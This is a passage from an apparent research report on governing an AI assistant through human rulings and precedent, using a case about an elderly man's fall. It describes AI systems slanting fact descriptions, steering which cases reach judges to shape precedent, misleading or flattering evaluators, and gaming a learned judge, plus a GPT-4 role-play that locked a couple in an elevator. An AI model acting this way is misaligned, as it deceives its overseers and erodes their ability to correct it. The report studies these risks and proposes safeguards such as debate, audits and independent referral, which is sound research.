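| Describing facts | a preferred ruling, and knowledge of what sways judges | training that rewards descriptions users or judges like |
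| Timing referrals | a lasting goal, a memory of the case base, and cases that can wait | training that rewards quick rulings, so that easy cases go first |
| Reading rulings | a preferred outcome in the present case | training that rewards the outcome without checking the reading |

Rewarding an AI for only one case at a time might not be enough to prevent such habits. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. The researchers rewarded agents only for the current round, so the agents should have learned to defect, and with the simplest training method they almost always did.

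The researchers then trained groups of agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many groups learned to cooperate. An agent that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher in the current one, so it was more likely to survive selection. Another common training method led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs, even without selection.

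An assistant's developers could make the same kind of selection by accident. Suppose they try 20 versions in 20 towns, each with its own case base, and keep the versions with the highest ratings after six months. A version whose referrals happened to produce many rulings for silence would have an advantage.

In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of selection changed users' interests faster, but only when the recommender was right more than 60% of the time. A weak assistant might therefore not show a habit that a stronger one would learn. The experiments used toy environments, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it would be.

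The skeptic's reply therefore depends on how developers train and choose the assistant. It is strongest if they reward the assistant for each case separately, never choose between versions using results that earlier rulings affect, and don't give it long-term goals. Even then, the reply doesn't rule out biased descriptions or readings, which can earn the assistant more reward within a single case.

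### Evidence from other tasks

The available experiments test whether models can win people's approval or change their minds, which an AI would need to do to influence a judge, but none of them tests a system of precedent.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on approximations of human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. After the training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. In one reading-comprehension experiment, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before the training.

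This result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. That incentive remains plausible, but designers can't use the original study to judge how strong its effect is.

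The evidence of sycophancy is stronger. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, models approved of users' actions in 51% of the r/AmItheAsshole conflicts where the human consensus was that the user was wrong.

Models can also be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran nearly 19,000 text conversations. AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters on a 100-point scale of agreement with British policies. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it only tied with debaters given extra coaching. Limiting the length of an assistant's submissions might therefore protect judges somewhat, but they would still face an advocate as persuasive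 as an elite debater.

An assistant might become persuasive without its developers intending it. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that even small models became significantly more persuasive when trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded persuasion. A developer who rewarded an assistant whenever judges accepted its recommendations would be giving it a similar reward.

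### Independent facts

The simplest protection against slanted descriptions is to have someone else gather the facts. A clerk could read the original conversation, phone the man and his daughter, and write the description without seeing the assistant's version.

This takes time, and the assistant may be the only witness. If it never asked the man whether he had hit his head, the transcript won't contain the answer, and he may not remember. The clerk could instead check a random sample of referrals. If the assistant's descriptions more often omitted facts that favored telling the family than facts that favored silence, designers would have evidence of bias.

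### An opposing advocate

Courts rely on each side to expose what the other leaves out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. For the daughter's call, one system could argue that the ruling on the fall requires silence, and the other that it doesn't.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people, using claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

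| What human judges received | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single AI advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

An assistant that adds its own recommendation when it refers a case resembles the single advocate, which did not help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate similarly raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1% and did better than a single adviser. Replacing the human judges with AI would be riskier. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

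Style can also sway the judges of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. When one side used a manipulative style of argument, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only the manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates.

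More argument may partly make up for a weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on an AI judge's feedback. A weakened judge that was also given a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as a standard judge that wasn't. But when both judges were given the same number of turns, the weakened judge was much easier to exploit.

All these experiments used questions with known answers, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) limits its test to such questions by design. A hard case about secrecy may have no answer that everyone would accept, so debate will probably help most with the factual parts, such as whether the description left out a head injury. The opposing advocate needs its own access to the original record to find such omissions. It should also be trained differently from the assistant, because two copies trained on the same ratings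 could overlook the same reasons for telling the family.

### Public rulings

Publishing the rulings would let outsiders notice if most of them favored silence, or if the assistant read some more broadly than others. But *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead* notes that parties who go to court regularly often settle unfavorable cases quietly. Published rulings would likewise leave out the disputes that the assistant never referred, so designers would also have to publish what it did in a random sample of those disputes, without exposing the families.

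Publication has another drawback, because developers may train the next assistant on the published rulings. If this training raised the accuracy of the assistant's predictions from 80% to 90%, selective referral could produce a case base in which 90% of the rulings favor silence, instead of 80%.

### Separating referral from obedience

Designers could have a separate system, rather than the assistant, choose which disputes to refer to human judges. This system would read the conversations and assign judges by lot. Its training shouldn't depend on users' ratings or the judges' rulings, and it should refer some cases at random in case its own choices are biased.

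Separation could also stop developers from accidentally selecting a version for the precedents it produced. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating agents among environments, so the benefits of one agent's choices went to another. In their simple tests, this nearly eliminated the unwanted behavior, with some exceptions in small groups. It didn't work well in the simulated news service. In the trial with 20 towns, developers could move each version to a new town every week, or have all versions share one case base. A favorable ruling would then help every version and give none an advantage.

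The separate system would still depend on the assistant's records, and one company might build both. That company is a repeat player in Galanter's original sense, with an interest in high ratings and low legal costs even if its AI has no goals. An independent body should therefore run the referral system and set the rules for choosing cases.

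## Turning accumulated rulings into written rules

After a few years, the case base might hold 3,000 rulings about secrets alone. The elderly man's daughter may want to know, before buying him an assistant, whether it would tell her if he fell. At five minutes per ruling, reading them all would take her 250 hours. Codification, which means summarizing a body of rulings as general written rules or replacing it with them, could give her an answer on one page.

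### Why case law becomes rules

American lawyers had the same problem a century ago. Courts in dozens of states were publishing decisions faster than anyone could read them, and many conflicted. In 1923 a group of judges, lawyers and professors founded the American Law Institute, which began to publish Restatements, books that set out the case law on subjects such as contracts and torts as numbered rules, each followed by comments and short example cases. Courts don't have to follow a Restatement, but they often do.

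Summarizing case law can also change it. In 1965 the second *Restatement of Torts* included a rule that made sellers liable for injuries from dangerously defective products even if they had been careful. Few courts had clearly adopted that rule, but most states did over the next two decades. Staff who summarized human rulings on an AI assistant's behavior could similarly settle questions that no human judge had decided.

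Searching past rulings is less of a burden for an AI than for a lawyer, because a program can search 3,000 rulings in moments. But families still need to know in advance what the assistant will do, and anyone checking the rulings for bias needs something short enough to read.

### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow defines a rule as a law whose requirements are settled before people act, such as a speed limit. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed," whoever judges the case afterwards decides much of what the law requires. A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so it is worth writing when similar cases come up often.

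Suppose a rule about secrets takes 500 hours to write and half an hour to apply, while deciding without a rule takes five hours per case. The rule saves time overall once the number of cases, $n$, satisfies

$$500 + 0.5n < 5n, \quad\text{or}\quad n > \frac{500}{4.5} \approx 111$$

This leaves out mistakes in unusual cases. Suppose the rule gives the wrong answer in a share $u$ of cases that a judge would have decided correctly, and each mistake does as much harm as wasting $h$ hours. The rule then pays after

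$$n = \frac{500}{4.5 - uh}$$

cases, and never pays if $uh$ is 4.5 or more. The table assumes that each mistake costs the equivalent of 100 hours.

| Share of cases the rule gets wrong | Cases before the rule pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 111 |
| 2% | 200 |
| 4% | 1,000 |
| 4.5% or more | never |

A designer could avoid most of these mistakes by sending unusual cases to a judge. If 5% of cases are unusual and the assistant recognizes all of them, the average case takes 0.75 hours and the rule starts to save time overall after about 118 cases. But an assistant that doesn't know why blood thinners matter won't refer falls by people who take them.

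Kaplow also recognized that a standard can turn into a rule if later courts treat the first decision under it as a precedent. A case base works this way, since each ruling makes similar cases easier to decide without anyone writing a complete rule in advance. An AI can apply either a rule or a precedent in seconds, so the choice between them depends less on the effort of applying them than on how many mistakes each causes and how many people need to know the answer beforehand.

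### Drafting rules by discussing cases

*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a website where community members write rules by discussing cases. Someone who sees a flaw in a draft rule adds a case that exposes it and labels the case with what the draft would require. Everyone then votes on what should happen in that case, regardless of the draft. If the majority vote differs from the label, the site shows a warning with a suggestion to edit the rule. Anyone who edits the rule must check whether the labels on its cases are still correct.

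Suppose a community drafts the rule "keep a competent person's health secrets from the family unless the risk is grave." Its cases might look like this:

| Case | Draft rule | Majority vote | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competent man bruises his knee | stay silent | stay silent | none needed |
| A competent man on blood thinners bumps his head | ambiguous | tell | say what "grave" means |
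| A competent man bruises his knee, and his daughter asks about it | stay silent | tell | add an exception for direct questions |

If the vote on the daughter's question were evenly split, rewording the rule wouldn't help, because people would disagree about the case itself.

Kuo and colleagues tested the PolicyCraft website with 68 students in two university courses, who spent three days writing rules about using generative AI in their classes. In each course, one group used the full version and the other used a version without the features for cases.

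| | Course 1, without cases | Course 1, PolicyCraft | Course 2, without cases | Course 2, PolicyCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules proposed | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| Share with majority support | 23% | 74% | 37% | 73% |

In the second course, the PolicyCraft group produced only one more well-supported rule than the other group. Its percentage of well-supported rules was higher mainly because it proposed fewer rules that failed. Students who used PolicyCraft did find it significantly easier to understand why people disagreed.

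Students from outside the courses didn't rate either group's rules significantly higher. Some found the PolicyCraft rules clearer about which uses were acceptable, while others found them too detailed to keep track of. One instructor wanted to merge overlapping rules. PolicyCraft also included AI writing assistants that the other version lacked, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the cases. The study measured support for the rules but didn't test how well they worked for deciding new cases.

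### Extracting principles by machine

With thousands of rulings, designers may want a program to write the first draft. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. They start with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers and look for a short list of principles, $c$, that would lead a language model, $M$, to make the same choices:

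$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad\text{with}\quad |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ is the original choices, $p_M(c)$ is the model's choices when it follows the list, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles. The program asks a model to propose principles to explain each choice. It then groups similar principles, picks one from each group, and keeps those that best predict the original choices.

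A model might score well on this test because it already shares people's preferences, so the researchers reversed every choice in one dataset, making the worse answer count as better. GPT-4o alone agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices. When it followed principles the program had extracted from 65 of them, it agreed with 66% of a separate set.

The program can easily lose exceptions, because by default it discards any principle that is relevant to less than 10% of the data. In the earlier example, blood thinners mattered in 20 of 900 falls, or about 2%, so a principle about them would be discarded. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which also draws on people's stated reasons and values, summarizes only the five principles closest to the center of each group. Summarizing a large group in full sometimes produced an overly long principle that just listed details, but in case law those details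 might be the exceptions.

A principle can also predict people's choices without being the reason they made them. Some of the lists that Findeis and colleagues extracted included principles that favored wordy or redundant answers, which the annotators probably didn't intend. Several different lists can fit the same choices equally well.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested the method with six combinations of models on three datasets. Using the extracted lists, a language model reproduced 64.5% of choices that had not been used to write them, compared with 50% for guessing. People often disagree about which chatbot answer is better, so no list could have reached 100%.

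A more serious problem is that the same list of principles can produce different decisions. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that read the whole list with a majority vote among the principles, and the two agreed only 73% of the time. Rewriting unclear principles using counterexamples raised agreement to 78%. Different models also agreed only 73% of the time on which answer a given principle favored.

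A list of reasons loses their ranking, among other things. A list might include "respect a competent person's privacy" and "protect people's health," but the ruling on the fall also establishes which takes priority when a competent man asks for secrecy. A summary should keep such rankings and the facts that led to them.

### Model specifications and constitutions

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want ChatGPT and Claude to behave. Both documents use example cases for some of the same purposes as human rulings, though the companies didn't compile them from a public body of such rulings. In OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in 2024, one person asks how to get away with shoplifting, and a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should refuse the first and help the second. The pair shows where the boundary lies more clearly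 than a general rule about crime would.

Examples clarify some principles much less than others. Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2025 version illustrates "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios. That version has a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by authority, so OpenAI's most basic rules prevail over a developer's instructions, which usually prevail over a user's. But this ranking can't settle a conflict between a principle and the example beneath it, because both have the same authority.

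Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 generally prefers judgment to strict rules, apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions. If Anthropic's more specific guidelines conflict with the constitution, the constitution prevails. Claude is supposed to look for the reading that makes the whole document most coherent, considering both the text and Anthropic's views about particular cases. Neither the general text nor the examples automatically prevail. This approach resembles Dworkin's theory of law, and outsiders may find its results as hard to predict as those of Dworkin's theory.

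*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that favoring judgment over rules should, in principle, make a constitution more robust to changing circumstances. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) instead favors detailed rules for the narrower task of classifying conversations. Its definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines, and a language model reads all of it for every conversation. Each rule is there to settle a boundary case that would otherwise be undecided.

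### Conflicting readings of the same text

A written rule helps people predict an AI's behavior only if the AI reads it as they do. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm, and asked it to play an elevator operator in a city locked down because of a deadly virus. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the elevator for their own safety.

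The researchers then had five open models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations tested. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit," they disagreed in more than 85%. A single dissenting model counted as disagreement, so many of the splits may have been four to one.

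Lawyers have methods for resolving disagreements over what a rule means. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could borrow these methods, including staying close to a rule's wording and looking to its purpose. A study by He and colleagues tested how 12 instructions based on legal interpretation affected the way AI models read rules. By default, the models tended to read rules broadly. Giving every model the same instruction usually reduced disagreement on the five rules that had divided them most, although some instructions worked much better for some rules than for others.

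Rewriting five ambiguous rules had a larger effect. He and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when two answers are equally common. For a rule about torture and slavery, entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 after the program changed "discourage and oppose" to "not promote or condone." But an answer that never criticizes slavery could satisfy the new rule and break the old one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, which suggests that reviewers need to compare difficult cases as well as the two texts. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent readings may still differ from what the rule's author intended.

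In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems on a larger scale. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs. Twelve models answered each request, and their answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

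The researchers also had three of the twelve models evaluate the OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec, and the results suggest that this divergence can reveal faults in the written rules. In a random sample, all five OpenAI models failed to clearly comply on 1.1% of requests. Among requests where their answers differed widely, the rate was 5.1%. When no model complies, the spec may contain contradictory requirements, though the models may also share a fault from training. The evaluators also often interpreted the spec differently, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time.

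Designers could use the same method to find cases for human judges, by giving several models a draft rule about secrets and sending the judges any cases on which the models disagree. This would miss any mistake that all the models share, such as treating every fall by someone on blood thinners as minor, so designers would still need random audits.

### Why written rules need new rulings

Hart called the uncertainty at the edges of general words "open texture." More definitions can't remove it, because the words in each definition have uncertain edges too. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* warns that codes could grow without end as people add definitions and exceptions that need definitions and exceptions of their own. Definitions can also have surprising effects. In 2022 a California court held that bumblebees could qualify for protection as "fish" under the state's endangered species law, because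 the law's definition of fish included invertebrates.

A new ruling can settle a doubtful case without anyone rewriting the rule. The draft rule about secrets depends on what counts as a "grave" risk. Suppose judges rule that a bruised knee is not grave but a bump on the head is grave for someone on blood thinners. Those rulings help decide a later case about a sprained wrist, and the wrist ruling helps decide the next one. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* describes this as triangulating the meaning of a word from precedents.

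When reasonable readings of a written rule conflict, the assistant should send the case to a human judge, as it should when readings of a ruling conflict, and attach the new ruling to the rule. If the assistant can't wait, it could follow the reading that risks the least irreversible harm and record that no human had approved that choice.

### Keeping the cases attached

A short rule and a full case base can serve different readers, which is a reason to keep the old rulings after writing a rule, even though some designers may prefer that people have only one text to consult. The daughter could read the rule, while the assistant and its auditors could look up the cases behind it. The rulings are also worth keeping because Chen and Zhang found that people and models often reproduced past decisions better from precedents than from written guidelines.

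Designers can also use the attached cases to test changes to the rule. If someone replaces "grave risk" with "risk of hospital treatment," a program can check the new wording against every ruling and list the results that changed. PolicyCraft prompts people to make this comparison when they edit a rule. Designers should keep a few rulings out of the drafting and test the rule on them, because a rule that fits the cases used to draft it may fail on others.

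A written rule doesn't have to match every ruling. If judges would decide some cases differently on another day, a rule that matches every ruling will probably include some mistakes. When the rule and a ruling conflict, the assistant should normally follow the ruling in cases with the same relevant facts, since a human judge considered those facts and the rule's author may not have. It should also report the conflict so people can add an exception to the rule or overrule the decision.

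This priority works only if the record links each rule to the rulings behind it. If judges later overrule the decision that a competent man's request justifies silence, someone can find every rule that relied on it and check whether each still has enough support. Without those links, the assistant could keep following a rule based on the overruled decision because nobody remembers where the rule came from.

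## Whether learning from rulings recreates the proxy problem

An assistant will meet situations that no human judge has considered, whether it follows written rules or the rulings behind them. The system that generalizes from them then has to estimate what a judge would say. That estimate is a proxy, so Goodhart's law could apply again if an AI optimizes it.

### The argument in steps

1. People can make only a limited number of rulings, but an assistant can meet an unlimited variety of situations.
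2. The generalizer fills the gaps by estimating what a human judge would rule.
3. Some of these estimates are too favorable.
4. An AI that looks for the action with the best estimate will tend to pick one of those.

The AI can exploit a wrong estimate without knowing it is wrong. Suppose it drafts many replies to the daughter's phone call, and the generalizer scores each by estimating how likely a judge is to approve it. A reply may score well because it is kind and honest, or because it repeats phrases from past opinions, such as "he is competent." The top-scoring reply probably scores well for both reasons.

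There is also an earlier gap, because a ruling is only evidence of what matters. The judge may have been tired, or nobody may have told her about a blow to the head. Let $v$ be how good an action really is, $j$ how good a judge would rule it to be, and $s$ the generalizer's score. Then

$$s - v = (s - j) + (j - v)$$

More rulings can reduce the generalizer's error, $s - j$, but not the judges' own error, $j - v$. Where people haven't yet settled what they want, such as how much privacy should count against a bruised knee, the judges' error may not exist, because their ruling helps settle the question. But judges can still be wrong about facts, such as whether the man hit his head.

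The argument matters much more when the AI can choose its words, its timing and a plan for the coming weeks than when it has only two options, such as telling the daughter or staying silent. The AI may also optimize without any further training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt. In one example, a revised prompt raised the share of a system's explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision worked by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

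### Choosing the best of 1,000 options

A simple calculation shows how much of a high score is error. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 possible plans for looking after the elderly man. Each plan has a true value, $V$, and an error, $X$, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The assistant sees only the score, $S = V + X$, and picks the plan with the highest score.

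The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The scores have a variance of 2, so the highest score is about $\sqrt{2} \times 3.24 \approx 4.6$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a score is real, which in this case becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)} = \frac{s}{2}$$

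The chosen plan's true value is therefore about 2.3, half its score.

| Number of options | Highest score | True value of the chosen option | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A wider search still helps here, because the chosen option's true value keeps rising. But the score overstates that value by a growing amount, so anyone who trusts the score will be increasingly overconfident.

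The judges' own errors limit how much a better generalizer can help. If those errors account for a quarter of the error variance, a perfect generalizer would raise the chosen plan's true value from 2.3 to 2.9. Reaching 3.2 would also require judges who made no errors.

### Rare but very large errors

The result is much worse if a few errors are very large. Suppose each plan also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a mistaken bonus of 10, perhaps because the generalizer misreads a confused man as competent. Among 1,000 plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the bonus. A plan with the bonus will almost always win, and if only one plan has it, that plan is on average no better than one picked at random. The winner's expected true value falls from 2.3 to about 1.0.

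A bonus of fixed size does limited damage, because a wide enough search will find a good plan among those that have it. This doesn't work if errors are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. A wider search then keeps finding larger errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail,

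$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

In other words, options with extremely high scores are no better on average than options chosen without looking at the score. If error and true value both have light tails, further optimization can keep increasing true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case, in which errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than true value. Among the top-scoring options, a higher score then tends to mean a lower true value.

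Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior, but Kwa and colleagues show that this may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average score a great deal while barely changing its overall behavior if it very occasionally produces something with an enormous score.

The available evidence on real reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. They caution that the errors are probably not independent of true value, and that future reward models could differ. They also point out that a bounded score prevents this kind of failure. A generalizer that estimates the probability of a judge's approval has a bounded score, since a probability cannot exceed 1. But the harm from a mistake is not bounded, and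 the generalizer might overrate a plan that risks the man's life by the same amount as one that annoys his daughter.

### Four ways the estimate can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimizing a proxy can make it diverge from the goal. Each could affect an assistant that learns from rulings.

| Variant | How the proxy fails | Example |
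|---|---|---|
| Regressional | choosing a high score also selects for favorable errors | the assistant sends the daughter a reply that the generalizer happens to overrate |
| Extremal | the highest scores lie outside the range where the proxy worked | judges approved of hiding minor falls for a few days, so the assistant hides every illness for years |
| Causal | acting on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal | judges trusted written requests because the men had thought about them, so the assistant gets everyone to sign a form |
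| Adversarial | someone with different goals exploits the proxy | a nephew who is stealing from the man coaches him to ask for secrecy |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional errors the easiest to handle, because Bayes' rule can correct for them. Suppose true values have a variance of 1. One plan closely resembles past cases and scores 3, with an error variance of 0.25. An unfamiliar plan scores 4, with an error variance of 3. The formula above gives expected true values of $3/1.25 = 2.4$ and $4/4 = 1$, so the assistant should choose the familiar plan. The correction makes better use of the score, but Manheim and Garrabrant stress that no correction can stop an inexact measure from diverging from its goal at the extremes.

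Extremal errors are harder to anticipate because the relationship between proxy and goal may change suddenly outside the familiar range. The generalizer can't use rulings about a few days of silence to estimate its error variance for years of silence.

Correcting causal errors requires new rulings on cases that the assistant has influenced. A judge who knows that the assistant hands every man a form will give less weight to a man's signature on it. Adversarial errors may return after each correction, because the nephew can adapt and published rulings would show him what to say. The assistant could also exploit the generalizer if its training gave it a stake in the result.

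### What happens when models optimize a learned judge

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization using a large reward model as the "gold standard" because human labels were too expensive. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against each small model and checked the results with the gold standard.

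When the system generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold-standard score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the system has moved from its original behavior, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using searches over up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of searches over up to 60,000.

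Larger reward models and more data improved the results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. Other evidence on size is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards, and other work in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter model.

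Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how hard a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of human feedback. They find that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the developer lets the system move from its original behavior, measured as the square of Gao and colleagues' $d$. If $K$ is too small, the developer wastes information. If it is much larger than $\log M$, the system may start to exploit errors in the proxy. In the theory, only a fraction $p$ of possible answers is relevant to any one request, so $K$ should grow with $\log(pM)$.

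As a rough example, suppose a case base contains the equivalent of 30 comparisons that bear on a new case. If we ignore constants, the assistant could choose the best of about 80 candidate actions before the risk of overoptimization becomes serious. With 3,000 relevant comparisons, it could choose from about 8,000. People would have done 100 times as much work, but the achievable improvement would rise by only about 50%.

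Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of $M$ with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. But for their smallest proxy, a formula with $\log M$ in place of $\sqrt{M}$ fitted about equally well.

Both experiments used a reward model in place of people, so they measured the generalizer's errors but not the judges'. They also used comparisons between answers, which may carry much less information than rulings with reasons. A case base might therefore support more optimization than the same number of comparisons, but neither experiment tested this.

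### Using precedents as limits

Designers could give the assistant an ordinary goal, such as helping the man take his pills, and use precedents only to rule out unacceptable ways of pursuing it. An action would get no extra credit for being more acceptable than necessary. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) separates goals and limits in a similar way. One model estimates how good an answer is, another estimates how unsafe it is, and the system subtracts a penalty only if the second estimate exceeds a limit. The paper acknowledges that both estimates may be wrong.

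*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why limits might be safer than scores. In its example, an AI controls two railway switches with four possible combinations of settings, one of which makes two trains crash. The AI's values could match people's on the other three and still rank the crash highest. With ten switches, there are 1,024 combinations, so an AI could agree with people about 99.9% of them and still aim for a crash.

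More generally, Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, a single disagreement is enough to make such a disastrous proxy possible. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a proxy is. If people do consider some outcomes perfect, optimizing the proxy is certain to end in disaster only if the proxy is wrong about all of those outcomes and at least one other. This suggests an advantage for limits, because if many actions share the top rating of "permitted," one forbidden action mistakenly given that rating can only tie with them.

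The assistant still chooses among permitted plans by how well they achieve its goal. Suppose it considers 10,000 acceptable plans and 10,000 that judges would forbid, and the generalizer wrongly permits 1% of the forbidden ones. If those 100 plans are no better at achieving the goal than the acceptable ones, the assistant will choose one of them about 1% of the time. However, people often forbid a plan because it gets results at someone's expense. Hiding the man's pills in his food may work better than reminding him to take them, so a search for effective plans could favor the 100 mistakes.

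If errors are independent, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 200,000 for a 95% chance that none of the 10,000 forbidden plans is permitted. But if every forbidden plan relied on the same misunderstanding of competence, the generalizer might block them all or permit them all.

### Acting only where a ruling clearly applies

The assistant could act only when a ruling clearly covers the case and refer everything else to people. It would then avoid many uncertain estimates, but it would decide fewer cases itself. In Morello and colleagues' drug cases, a program that acted only when all applicable precedents agreed decided 69% of cases. If a million households each had one unclear situation a week and the assistant decided the same share, people would have to rule on the other 310,000. At ten minutes per ruling, that would take about 1,300 people working full time.

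*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why asking people may not be enough. It studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and apply what it learns to similar situations. In the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations over time is still nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the agent knows in advance what kinds of policy the mentor might follow, and those policies are simple enough to learn in ordinary settings where no mistake is fatal, avoiding catastrophe is no harder than ordinary learning.

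A system of precedent also relies on applying rulings to similar situations, so its safety depends on how well it judges similarity. If the assistant has no factor for whether someone takes blood thinners, it can't distinguish a fall that is dangerous because of them from a minor one, and a ruling on minor falls seems to clearly apply. Searching for good plans makes this worse, because plans that are dangerous for an unrecorded reason can pass every check and then be ranked only by effectiveness.

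### Correcting mistakes with new rulings

Judges can respond to a bad decision with a new ruling, which is probably the best reason to expect precedent to do better than a fixed objective. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimization, though with diminishing gains.

Correction also changes which errors remain. Suppose people would notice the harm from 80 of the 100 wrongly permitted plans but not from the other 20. Each time people notice a problem, a judge forbids that plan and the assistant moves to the next most effective one. It will eventually reach one of the 20 and stay there, because nobody complains. The system will then seem to have improved, even though it may be doing harm every day. Designers would need random audits to find out, and even an auditor might not recognize the harm.

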